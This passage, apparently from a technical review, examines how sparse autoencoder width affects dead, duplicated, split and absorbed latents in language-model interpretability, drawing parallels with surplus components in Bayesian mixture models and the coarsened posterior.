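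But the narrowest SAE left 551 latents unused, while the next wider SAE used 731 more latents than the narrowest did. Either the narrowest SAE could have used its dead latents, or the additional ones in the wider SAE were near-copies that added little. Counting the latents in use can't distinguish these explanations. Slow growth in the number of live latents doesn't by itself show that capacity is unneeded, since the number also grew slowly on Qwen3-8B, where the auxiliary loss could keep far more latents alive.

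*ELROND*'s data set may have been too small to train a wide SAE. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on up to 2.39 billion activation vectors from the weather model GraphCast. They counted a latent as dead only after it had failed to respond to 5 million vectors in a row, a hundred times as many as *ELROND*'s whole data set contains. Even with the auxiliary loss, SAEs with more latents or a smaller k needed more data to revive their dead latents, and some with a small k never revived all of them.

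MacMillan and Ouellette found that width made no measurable difference to the loss in their sparsest SAEs, but they point out that training may have failed to revive dead latents. Latents that stay dead can't lower the loss, so this result doesn't establish that the extra latents were surplus.

The distribution of the *ELROND* data could also have caused latents to die. Principal component analysis kept only 74 of 2,048 directions for "monster", so the variance may be concentrated enough to keep most latents from activating, as it was on Evo1. Neither *ELROND* nor *Med-SegLens* describes an auxiliary loss or other means of reviving latents. *Med-SegLens* trained on reconstruction error alone and attributed the higher share of dead latents in its widest dictionary to over-parameterisation. Both explanations could be right, but neither study restarted the dead latents to see whether the loss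 would fall.

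## Experiments in which the true number of features is known

With synthetic data, researchers choose the features, so they can give an SAE a known number of surplus latents and see what happens to them. In the few experiments that do this, the surplus latents sometimes drop out of use, depending on the noise, the penalty and the encoder.

### Dictionaries with too many atoms

Dictionary learning is an older method that, like an SAE, describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms. An algorithm searches for the best coefficients for each data point separately, instead of computing them with an encoder. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) studied dictionaries with more atoms than are needed to describe the data.

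They generated data from 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions. Each data point combined three atoms with random coefficients and no noise. They fitted dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms to 300 data points, allowing three atoms per point, and ran everything 20 times. To measure recovery, they took the squared distance from each true atom to the nearest learned one, ignoring sign, and averaged over the true atoms. The result is zero if every true atom has an exact match, regardless of the surplus atoms.

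Surplus atoms improved recovery up to a point. They also lowered the error on new data. A perfect dictionary of 70 atoms would have had no error to lower, so the training algorithm must have been missing the best solution at the correct width. In much wider dictionaries, 300 points were too few and the results got worse again. When Sulam and colleagues retrained only the successful atoms from their original starting values, performance was worse. This counts against one possible explanation for the gain, that a larger dictionary starts with more guesses, some of which happen to be close to true atoms.

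The surplus atoms were easy to identify. In a dictionary of 100 atoms trained on 500 points, each atom was either very close to a true one or far from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often to represent the data. Keeping only the 70 most-used atoms preserved much of the gain in recovery. This requires knowing the true number of atoms. When it is unknown, Sulam and colleagues suggest estimating it from the usage of the least-used atom, which dropped sharply as soon as the dictionary had more than 70 atoms.

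They explain the improved recovery with an upper bound on the recovery error R. For n data points that each use k true atoms, a dictionary of J atoms in D dimensions satisfies, with high probability,

$$\frac k4 R\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_1(x_i)\;-\;\zeta\,(k-1)\;+\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{DJ\log n}{n}}\right).$$

Here ℓ₁(x) is half the squared error when a single atom reconstructs x, and ζ is a nonnegative correction for overlap between atoms. Widening the dictionary can lower the first term but raises the last term, which matches the rise and fall in the experiments.

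The bound works when each point uses one atom, but it can fail when k = 2. Suppose every data point is the sum or difference of two true atoms. A dictionary containing all these sums and differences, rescaled to length one, reconstructs each point with a single atom, so the first term is zero. If the bound held, R would also go to zero with enough data. But if the true atoms are nearly perpendicular, every learned atom is about 45 degrees from the nearest true one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the combined latents that L1 and TopK both favour.

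Noise can also cause a wide dictionary to learn combinations of true atoms. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that with noisy data and enough surplus atoms, some wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, even with unlimited data and a perfect search for the coefficients. This wrong dictionary contains a fine grid of combinations of two true atoms, so k of its atoms can approximate a combination of 2k true ones. The signal is made of only k true atoms, so the extra capacity is used to fit noise.

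If the coefficients are bounded, this construction needs on the order of p²D atoms, where p is the true number of atoms. For 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, that is about 245,000, ignoring constants, while Sulam and colleagues tested at most 500. When they added noise in one experiment, the benefit of surplus atoms shrank gradually. The two results are compatible, but the clear separation between used and unused atoms may not hold in very wide dictionaries.

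Chidambaram and colleagues propose hiding some coordinates of each data point, choosing the coefficients from the visible coordinates and measuring the error on the hidden ones. If the noise is independent across coordinates, fitting the noise in the visible coordinates doesn't reduce the error on the hidden ones. In their experiments, masking improved recovery, and improved it more when the dictionary had more surplus atoms.

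### Looking for the right width

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, ran a similar experiment with SAEs. Their data had 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, with about five features active on each input. Some features were more common than others, some tended to occur together, and each active feature had a random strength. They varied the SAEs' width and L1 coefficient, and measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each feature and the nearest latent's direction, averaged over the features.

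Recovery was almost complete at widths from one to eight times the number of features and declined only slowly beyond that. Wider SAEs needed a larger L1 coefficient, at least partly because the loss divided the penalty by the width. With the same coefficient, an SAE eight times as wide had an eighth of the penalty for the same latent values. Sharkey later called this division "pretty silly". *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication with public code, reproduced the synthetic results.

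Sharkey and colleagues then looked for signs of the right width that an analyst could use without knowing the features:

- Dead latents were almost absent when the SAE had no more latents than there were features. They appeared when the SAE was too wide or the penalty too strong.
- Over a range of L1 coefficients, both parts of the loss stayed roughly constant, and recovery was high within that range. SAEs that were too narrow had no such range.
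- The directions in an SAE of the right width closely matched those in wider SAEs. The reasoning was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

Dead latents, the loss and a close match with wider SAEs are all ambiguous evidence about whether an SAE has the right width. A strong sparsity penalty can kill latents that are needed to represent the data, so dead latents alone don't show that an SAE is too wide. Sharkey and colleagues found it hard to infer the right width from the loss. An SAE that is too narrow could also closely match wider ones if it has learned the most common features.

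The recovery measure doesn't show what happened to the surplus latents either, because it leaves out every latent that isn't the nearest match to some feature. Sharkey and colleagues expected most surplus latents, including less accurate copies of other latents, to die, but they acknowledged that the measure would miss any copies that survived.

The signs were also much less clear on a small language model. Even the widest SAEs had no dead latents, which the post presented as very weak evidence that one 256-dimensional model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough.

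### What surplus latents learn

*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the work on feature absorption, examined surplus latents one by one. Its data had four orthogonal features (A, B, C and D) in 20 dimensions. Each was present 20% of the time, independently of the others, and had strength 1 when present. The SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty and had eight latents, four more than the number of features.

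| What the eight latents became | Ordinary SAE | SAE with tied weights |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 4 | 4 |
| Dead | 2 | 4 |
| Duplicate of another latent | 1 | 0 |
| Combination of A and B | 1 | 0 |

In the ordinary SAE, when A and B occurred together, only the combination latent fired, which is the outcome the L1 penalty favours. One latent could fit this pair exactly because both features always had the same strength. In Sharkey and colleagues' data, two features could occur in any proportion and a single latent would fit only one proportion, so combination latents were less useful.

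The loss doesn't explain why two latents died. C and D occurred together as often as A and B did, so a latent for C and D would have lowered the loss as much as one for A and B. Training didn't turn either of the dead latents or the duplicate into such a latent. Even with only four features, the number of dead latents was neither the true surplus of four nor the number an optimal SAE would have left idle.

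The SAE with tied weights found the true features. Tying makes each latent use the same direction to detect a feature as to reconstruct it. In the ordinary SAE, the latent for A can learn to switch off when B is present, so that the combination latent represents the pair. With tied weights, the latent for A can't do this without also changing the direction it reconstructs. The tied SAE still found all the features when A was present every time B or C was. Its surplus latents ended up like empty mixture components because tying restricts the encoder, not because training favored fewer latents.

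Tying the weights stopped helping when the SAE was too narrow. With 20 features in 50 dimensions and five latents, a tied SAE learned the five features that contributed most to the reconstruction error, as long as all the features were independent. When another feature co-occurred with two of these, the latents for those two also learned part of it. A tied SAE with a single latent learned a blend of a parent feature and its two children. So tied weights separate correlated features only if the SAE is wide enough, and the analyst usually can't check that.

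### A plateau that depends on the penalty

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network must determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even, which limits how many meaningful features it can have. The SAEs had 32 to 1,024 latents, or between half and 16 times the number of neurons, and L1 coefficients from 0.01 to 10.

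With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the SAE grew wider. At 0.01 the number kept growing across all the widths tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

This measured number is not a count of live latents. If p_j is latent j's share of the total activation over the data set, the number is

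$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j} p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

A hundred equally active latents give F = 100. If ten of them account for 90% of the activation and the other 90 share the remaining 10%, F is only about 17. A wider SAE could therefore gain many weakly active latents without changing F much, so the plateau doesn't show that surplus latents died.

The parity experiment also has no exact count to compare the plateau with. In a separate test, Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs with 40 latents on toy networks that packed 20 features into five neurons. F correlated at 0.94 with the same measure calculated from the toy networks' own weights. This shows that F rises and falls with the amount of superposition, but not that its values are accurate. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks analysed with the same SAE settings.

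The parity result resembles the concentration threshold in mixtures, because in both cases a number set before fitting determines whether extra parts stay in use. With a suitable value, the analyst can choose a generous width without increasing the number in use. But the concentration α determines which of several equally good fits the posterior favours, while the L1 coefficient c changes which reconstruction has the lowest loss. Using another latent to correct a residual lowers the loss only if the residual exceeds c/2, which is 0.05 at c = 0.1 and 0.005 at c = 0.01. A smaller coefficient therefore leaves more small errors for extra latents to correct.

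The L1 cutoff also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, the coefficient would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect, so the value 0.1 doesn't carry over to a network whose activations have a different scale. The mixture threshold of m/2 depends only on the number of parameters per component. More data also strengthen a mixture's tendency to empty surplus components, whereas the SAE loss is an average over inputs, so adding inputs doesn't strengthen its penalty.

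The L1 penalty can't explain why copies would disappear either, because copying a latent doesn't change the penalty. The encoder may have contributed to the plateau, because Bereska and colleagues used tied weights, which were enough to eliminate the surplus latents in *Broken Latents*. The parity experiment would be worth repeating with an ordinary, untied encoder.

### Benchmarks without surplus latents

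Two larger synthetic studies from 2026 are more realistic in some ways, but neither gave an SAE more latents than there were features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and others are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE width of only 4,096 because they assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

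When SAEs could use an average of only 15 latents per input, some latents died in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. Matryoshka SAEs also train nested subsets of their latents to reconstruct the input. There were four times as many features as latents, so a shortage of features to learn can't explain the dead latents. Most of them still fired occasionally, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the SAEs had settled into poor local minima. SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty didn't have this problem if the penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

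The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can be misleading when features are correlated. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the correlations, most types of SAE reconstructed the data better, but their latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. This fits earlier findings that SAEs exploit correlations by mixing features in one latent.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set the width equal to the number of features. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and they set the SAEs' L0 to 20 as well. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered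 99.9% of the features.

When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE of exactly the right width can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while most of its latents match no feature. If all 3,200 latents were alive, counting them would give the correct number of features even though the SAE had recovered few of them.

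This test is hard because an absent feature's direction still overlaps slightly with those of the 20 or so present features. These overlaps add up to a random value with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45, so on a typical input about 40 absent features would look at least as strong as a feature present with strength 1. SAEs that fail here might still succeed with fewer features per dimension.

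Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual quality scores would reveal such failures in a language model. They trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. On Gemma-2-2B, one of these SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an unrestricted SAE. The two also scored similarly on interpretability and on editing facts. But the restricted SAEs still had considerable freedom to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature. An SAE with fixed decoder directions explained only 58% of the variance.

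### What a decisive experiment would vary

The experiments with surplus parts had few features per dimension: 1.4 for Sulam and colleagues, 2 for Sharkey and colleagues, and 0.2 in *Broken Latents*. *SynthSAEBench* used 21 features per dimension and Korznikov and colleagues used 32, but neither had surplus latents. So none of these studies shows what surplus latents do under heavy superposition.

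A better test would vary the number of features and the width separately. For example, it could use 500, 1,000 and 2,000 features in 100 dimensions, and train SAEs with widths from a quarter to 16 times the number of features. If SAEs prune as mixtures do, the number of live latents should level off near the true number of features in each case. If the plateau moves with the L1 coefficient or the starting weights for a fixed number of features, it mostly reflects how the analyst trained the SAE. *SynthSAEBench*'s software already lets users change the number of features, their correlations and how much their strengths vary.

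The experimenter should also sort the latents into matches, duplicates, combinations and dead ones, since errors could cancel and leave the total correct. The revival test would then separate surplus latents from stuck ones. The experimenter should also vary the amount of training data to see whether pruning strengthens with more data, as it does in a mixture.

The most direct test of emptying would start an SAE at the correct dictionary and add a copy of each latent, where the original could begin with 98% of the activation and the copy with 2%. Variational Bayes emptied the smaller mixture component with the same split and α = 0.1, but nothing in the L1 loss would make the copy shrink. If the copies survived but surplus latents still died in ordinary runs, the deaths would have to result from the training path.

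## What wider dictionaries learn from language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers can't count an SAE's surplus latents directly. They can only train SAEs of different widths on the same activations and compare the latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, did this with eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small.

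| Width | 768 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2.72 | 2.22 | 1.89 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| L0 | 35.2 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 42.9 | 42.4 | 43.9 |

L0 hardly changed from a width of 3,072 upwards, so the errors at those widths are comparable. Doubling the width from 3,072 lowered the error by 14%, and the last doubling lowered it by 6%. The fit of a mixture barely improves once K passes K\*, but these SAEs did not reach such a point, so at least some of the extra latents must be helping to reduce the error. The live latents that a wider SAE adds fall into four kinds.

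| Kind of latent | Direction | When it fires | Effect of adding it to the narrow SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Unlike any narrow latent | On inputs the narrow SAE reconstructs badly | Error falls |
| Finer version | Close to one narrow latent | On some of that latent's inputs | Error usually rises unless the broad latent goes |
| Near-copy | Close to another latent in the same wide SAE | On the same inputs as the other, or in turns with it | Error rises if the narrow SAE already has the direction |
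| Combination | Between two or more narrow latents | Where those latents fire together | Error rises unless the separate latents go |

A latent in a wide SAE that matches one in a narrow SAE may be the same latent found again, so the match alone doesn't make it surplus. It is a near-copy only if the wide SAE has a second latent with the same function.

Bricken and colleagues gave the first reported example of splitting, in which latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text replaced one broad base64 latent. Letters and digits are visible in the string, but the third latent depends on what the string encodes. The narrow dictionary had no latent for that distinction, so the split revealed something about the network. However, one family of latents can't show how common such cases are.

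### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to measure this. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could copy one latent, including its encoder weights, from a wide SAE into a narrow one and see whether the error fell. They didn't retrain anything afterward.

This test detects whether the narrow SAE was missing more than half of what the copied latent contributes, measured by squared length. Suppose the latent contributes a vector of length 1 on some input, and the narrow SAE already reconstructs a share s of that vector's squared length. Before the copy, the squared error in this part of the input is 1 − s. Afterwards the shared part appears twice, and the squared error is s. The error therefore falls only if s is less than 1/2. If a single narrow latent supplies the overlap, at cosine similarity c, then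 s = c², and the copy stops reducing the error at c = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The measured switch was close to that. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up of the work, give the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents of one SAE to the 768-latent SAE:

| Highest cosine similarity to a narrow latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
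| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

They call the latents in the top row novel and those in the bottom row reconstruction latents. For this pair of SAEs, 43% were novel and 57% reconstruction latents, though the post's summary gives 35% and 65%. The cosine rule agreed with the error test for 80% of the latents. For two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the best threshold was 0.4. It may have been lower there because several narrow latents can each overlap a little with a wide one and together cover more than half of it.

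Most of the 879 reconstruction latents are probably successors to the 768 latents in the narrow SAE. If each narrow latent has one successor in the wide SAE, only 111 reconstruction latents are additional, and nearly all the added width went to novel latents. Differences between training runs can't account for many of the novel latents, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width.

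One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the narrow SAE respond to words such as "suggest" and "surely", and their cosine similarity to it is 0.35 or less. Both SAEs have larger errors on inputs where this latent fires, but the increase is 0.59 for the narrow SAE and 0.29 for the wide one.

Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, but it also raised L0 from 35 to 53, and an SAE with more active latents should reconstruct better anyway. To bring in the reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues linked every narrow latent to the wide ones above the threshold and swapped each linked group. Most swaps raised the error slightly when done alone, but nearly all lowered L0. So the reconstruction latents mostly let the SAE describe the same information with fewer active latents.

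Bussmann and Leask then started from the narrowest SAE and worked up through seven widths, keeping only latents whose similarity to everything already collected was below 0.7. They kept 40,214 of the 97,536 latents in those SAEs. With its decoder retrained, the collection had a lower error than the SAE with 98,304 latents. The lower error alone doesn't show that 40,214 latents are enough, because the collection may also have a higher L0. A smaller collection of 10,485 latents already had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width, and a reader of the post advised always judging error and L0 together.

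### Taking wide latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were close to several narrow latents at once, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction.

The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. To check that the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

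The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of width 3,072. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Much of the wide dictionary is therefore made of directions that a narrow one already has.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could reflect poor reconstruction, or information specific to Einstein that no mixture of "scientist" and "German" captures. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, with a width that somebody had to choose and the same incentive to combine features, so the parts it finds may not be basic units either.

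### Why no width gives canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their stitching results show that narrow SAEs are incomplete, and their meta-SAE results show that many latents in wide SAEs aren't atomic. Because widening a dictionary makes it more complete but less atomic, they conclude that no single width gives canonical units and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task.

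The experiments support this for ordinary SAEs on two fairly small language models. They don't show that the networks lack canonical units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist. Training with a different objective might reveal them.

No single width was best at everything. When Leask and colleagues used a single latent to detect known properties of text, the best width varied among eight data sets. Wider SAEs tended to do worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though not with every increase in width. *SAEBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, likewise found that wider dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had more interpretable latents, but could be worse at isolating concepts unless the SAE had a hierarchical design.

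### Absorption grows with width

A new latent can also change what an old one does. Chanin and colleagues measured this with a spelling task whose answers are known. They prompted a language model to name the first letter of a word and recorded its activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activations. They then looked for SAE latents that detected the same letters.

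To detect splitting, they gave a classifier one latent, then two, then three, and counted a split whenever another latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found.) In one SAE, capital and lower-case L had separate latents. Such a split does little harm to interpretation because both latents are easy to recognise.

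Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, a latent for "short" fired in place of the main S latent. Its direction was only a fifth as similar to the S probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off damaged the model's spelling of "short", but had little effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the S component from its direction.

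Their absorption rate is the share of words correctly classified by the probe on which no main latent activates and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher at a width of about 65,000 than at 16,000, and higher at lower L0. This makes sense because a wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents, each of which can activate in place of the latent for a letter.

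These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts only cases where the parent latent doesn't fire at all. In a toy experiment where the parent feature varied in strength, the parent latent often kept firing at about a fifth of its usual value when the child feature was present. Chanin and colleagues also chose their thresholds by inspecting the data, and first letters are only one kind of hierarchy. *HiPACE* (2026) fixes its measure using one group of concept families before scoring unseen ones from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in hierarchies.

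After absorption, the S latent may still have almost the same decoder direction as its counterpart in the narrow SAE. Comparing decoder directions would therefore miss the change, and only comparing when the latents fire would reveal it.

### Several latents for one subspace

Some families of split latents may represent a single feature with more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in GPT-2's activations, and a circle needs two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how many latents an SAE needs for such a feature. If the feature has d dimensions and size t, the SAE uses k latents at a time (with k below d), and the error may be at most ε, then the number is at least proportional to

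$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

An SAE that activates one latent at a time needs 32 latents to represent a circle, and about 400 to represent a sphere, with an error of at most a tenth of the feature's size. If it can activate two latents at once, three directions spaced evenly around the circle's plane can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. When there are latents to spare, the sparsity penalty favours activating one latent at a time, so the number of latents depends more on the permitted error than on the feature.

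Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative makes a group of directions the basic unit. The TopK rule selects whole groups, and a separate penalty limits how many dimensions each group uses. Earlier work had found 35 latents for time in a GPT-2 SAE: nine for days, sixteen for months and ten for years. In the grouped SAE, one group of six directions responded to all three and to seasons.

In the raw activations, 90% of the variance for these concepts took 14 dimensions. Six directions can't hold all of it, so 29 of the 35 latents weren't necessarily redundant. The latents also label particular days and months, while the group gives a position in a space that researchers still have to interpret. The same part of the network counts as one group, six directions or 35 latents, depending on the unit.

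Grouping also reduced absorption on the first-letter task. With the same data and training budget on GPT-2, the average rate was 26.7% for an SAE with an L1 penalty, 11.4% for an ordinary TopK SAE and 4.6% for the grouped one. Most of the improvement over the L1 SAE therefore came with the TopK rule.

A reader of the stitching post suggested checking how often the latents in a split family fire together, which should be often if they are coordinates of one subspace and rarely if they are alternative categories. Bussmann and Leask replied that the 768-latent SAE had one weekday latent, roughly the average of the single-day latents in the 49,152-latent SAE. They had also found latents that cover several days, so the family was not simply a set of seven alternatives.

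### Nearly parallel latents in one dictionary

Finding duplicate latents requires comparing latents within one dictionary, whereas stitching compares two dictionaries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, searched more than 600 SAEs for pairs of latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They argue that if an SAE has more latents than there are concepts, the extra latents must either die or share a concept with another latent. These two outcomes correspond to the emptying and merging of surplus mixture components.

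Most of the aligned pairs don't behave like simple copies. In an average SAE, the two latents fired at largely separate positions in the text in 21.5% of the pairs. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other also fired, as a finer version of a broad latent would. The remaining pairs, about 63%, fit neither pattern.

Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for latents that have nearly the same direction and divide that direction's occurrences between them. Their example is a pair from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations in places where neither latent was active, both directions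 raised the score of the same next word, and their overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The two latents therefore have much the same effect in those contexts. Their directions had a similarity of only 0.74, however, and the difference matters for the comparison with mixtures. When two mixture components have merged, deleting one and giving its weight to the other leaves the density exactly as it was. If one latent has to stand in for another at cosine similarity c, it misses a share 1 − c² of the squared length:

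| Cosine similarity | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.74 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 51% |

Two latents with a similarity of 0.7 are thus far from merged, and the finer directions may reflect real structure. For one of them to be redundant, their similarity must be close to 1 and a single latent must be able to fire wherever either did, which may be impossible with only one encoder. One can test this by replacing the pair with one latent, retraining briefly and comparing the loss at the same L0. The second latent was redundant if the loss returns to its old value, while a higher loss means the pair held structure that one latent can't express.

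By this standard, the "make sure" latent and the other novel latents show structure that the narrow SAE missed. The evidence on reconstruction latents is mixed, since many add little new information but make the description sparser. Their usefulness depends on whether sparsity is valuable in itself. That question doesn't arise for a merged mixture component.

Removing the least-used latents wouldn't remove the aligned pairs either. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had on average 1.64 times as many aligned partners as active latents overall. An emptied mixture component is easy to find because its weight is tiny, but aligned pairs are most common among the latents that contribute most.

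## When no finite number of parts is correct

The pruning theorems assume a true number of components, K\*, which exists only if the analyst's chosen component family has exactly the right shape. There is no reason to expect real groups of cells or galaxies to be exactly normal, and nobody has shown that a language model's activations are sums of a finite list of fixed directions. Without K\*, the number of components in a fitted mixture keeps growing as data accumulate, much as SAEs use more latents when they are made wider.

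### Components of slightly the wrong shape

Suppose the data come from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. No finite mixture of normals matches it exactly, but mixtures with more components can come closer. If the analyst puts a prior on K, the posterior would settle on K\* if the component family were correct. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that when the family is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every fixed number of components tends to zero as the amount of data grows.

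The proof first shows that the posterior concentrates around the true distribution, because mixtures can approximate that distribution arbitrarily closely. It then shows that, for any given k, all mixtures with at most k components are at least some fixed distance from the true distribution. Once the posterior lies almost entirely within that distance, it assigns those mixtures almost no probability. The conditions are mild, and normal components with unknown means and covariances satisfy those on the component family.

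If the prior sets a maximum number of components, the posterior typically ends up at that maximum, so the choice of maximum determines how many components are found. In a correctly specified mixture with a small α, by contrast, a generous maximum does little harm because the surplus components empty.

Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. The posterior concentrated on the right number of components when the data came from one or two normals, but shifted to larger numbers as the sample grew when the data came from one or two Laplace distributions. It also shifted upwards when 99% of the data came from two normals and 1% from a Laplace distribution. At least one extra component was reasonable in that case, because the Laplace points formed their own group. On gene-expression data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the posterior matched the known number of groups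 when the sample had 100 cells and was too high for larger samples. A more flexible component family wouldn't solve the problem unless it was exactly right.

### How fast the best number grows

This happens because the penalty for complexity grows like log n, where n is the number of data points, while the benefit of a better fit grows like n (Miller and Dunson, 2015, *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*). Suppose an extra component improves the average log-likelihood by only 0.001 per data point and has a penalty of 1.5 log n. With 1,000 points, the gain is 1 and the penalty is about 10, so the component isn't worth having. With 100,000 points, the gain is 100 and the penalty is about 17, so it is worth having. A smaller α can only delay this, because it doesn't make the penalty grow like n.

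To find the best K, suppose the misfit per data point falls as C·K^(−a), and each component adds c·(log n)/n. (This c is unrelated to the L1 coefficient.) The total is

$$C K^{-a}+\frac{cK\log n}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

$$aCK^{-a-1}=\frac{c\log n}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K_{\text{best}}=\left(\frac{aCn}{c\log n}\right)^{1/(1+a)}.$$

The best K grows without limit as the sample size increases, but it is finite at any given sample size. With C = 1, a = 2 and c = 1.5, it is about 6 for 1,000 points and 46 for a million.

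How fast the best K grows with n depends on how the misfit falls as K increases. If the misfit falls exponentially, the best K grows only about as fast as log n. If it reaches zero at some K\*, the best K stops growing there. If it levels off at a constant above zero, that constant doesn't affect the best K, because it disappears from the derivative. The best K keeps growing as long as the rest of the misfit keeps falling as a power of K.

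### Tolerating a known amount of misfit

Miller and Dunson's remedy is a coarsened posterior, which conditions on the model having produced some data set close to the observed one, whereas an ordinary posterior conditions on the model having produced the observed data itself. They treat the distance as uncertain and give it an exponential prior with mean 1/n₀ (they write α for n₀).

When Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance, this is approximately the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/n₀). The data then count as

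$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n\,n_0}{n+n_0}$$

points, which is close to n for small samples and never exceeds n₀. Putting n_eff into the growth formula in place of n, with the same constants as before and n₀ = 1,000, makes the best K level off:

| Data points | Best K, ordinary posterior | Best K, coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 46 | 6 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 401 | 6 |

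Miller and Dunson tested the method by fitting normal components to data from two skewed groups. With n₀ = 100, the coarsened posterior favoured two components even at 10,000 points, while the ordinary posterior used more and more as the data grew. They also fitted the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. For n₀ between about 100 and 500, the components matched the three or four large groups visible in a histogram, but the ordinary posterior split these groups into many small pieces.

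The coarsened posterior fits the data less closely than the ordinary posterior does. It also stays spread out however much data arrive, so its estimates are less precise than they need to be if the model is nearly right. Approximating it by raising the likelihood to a power is justified when the data can take only finitely many values, and is heuristic otherwise.

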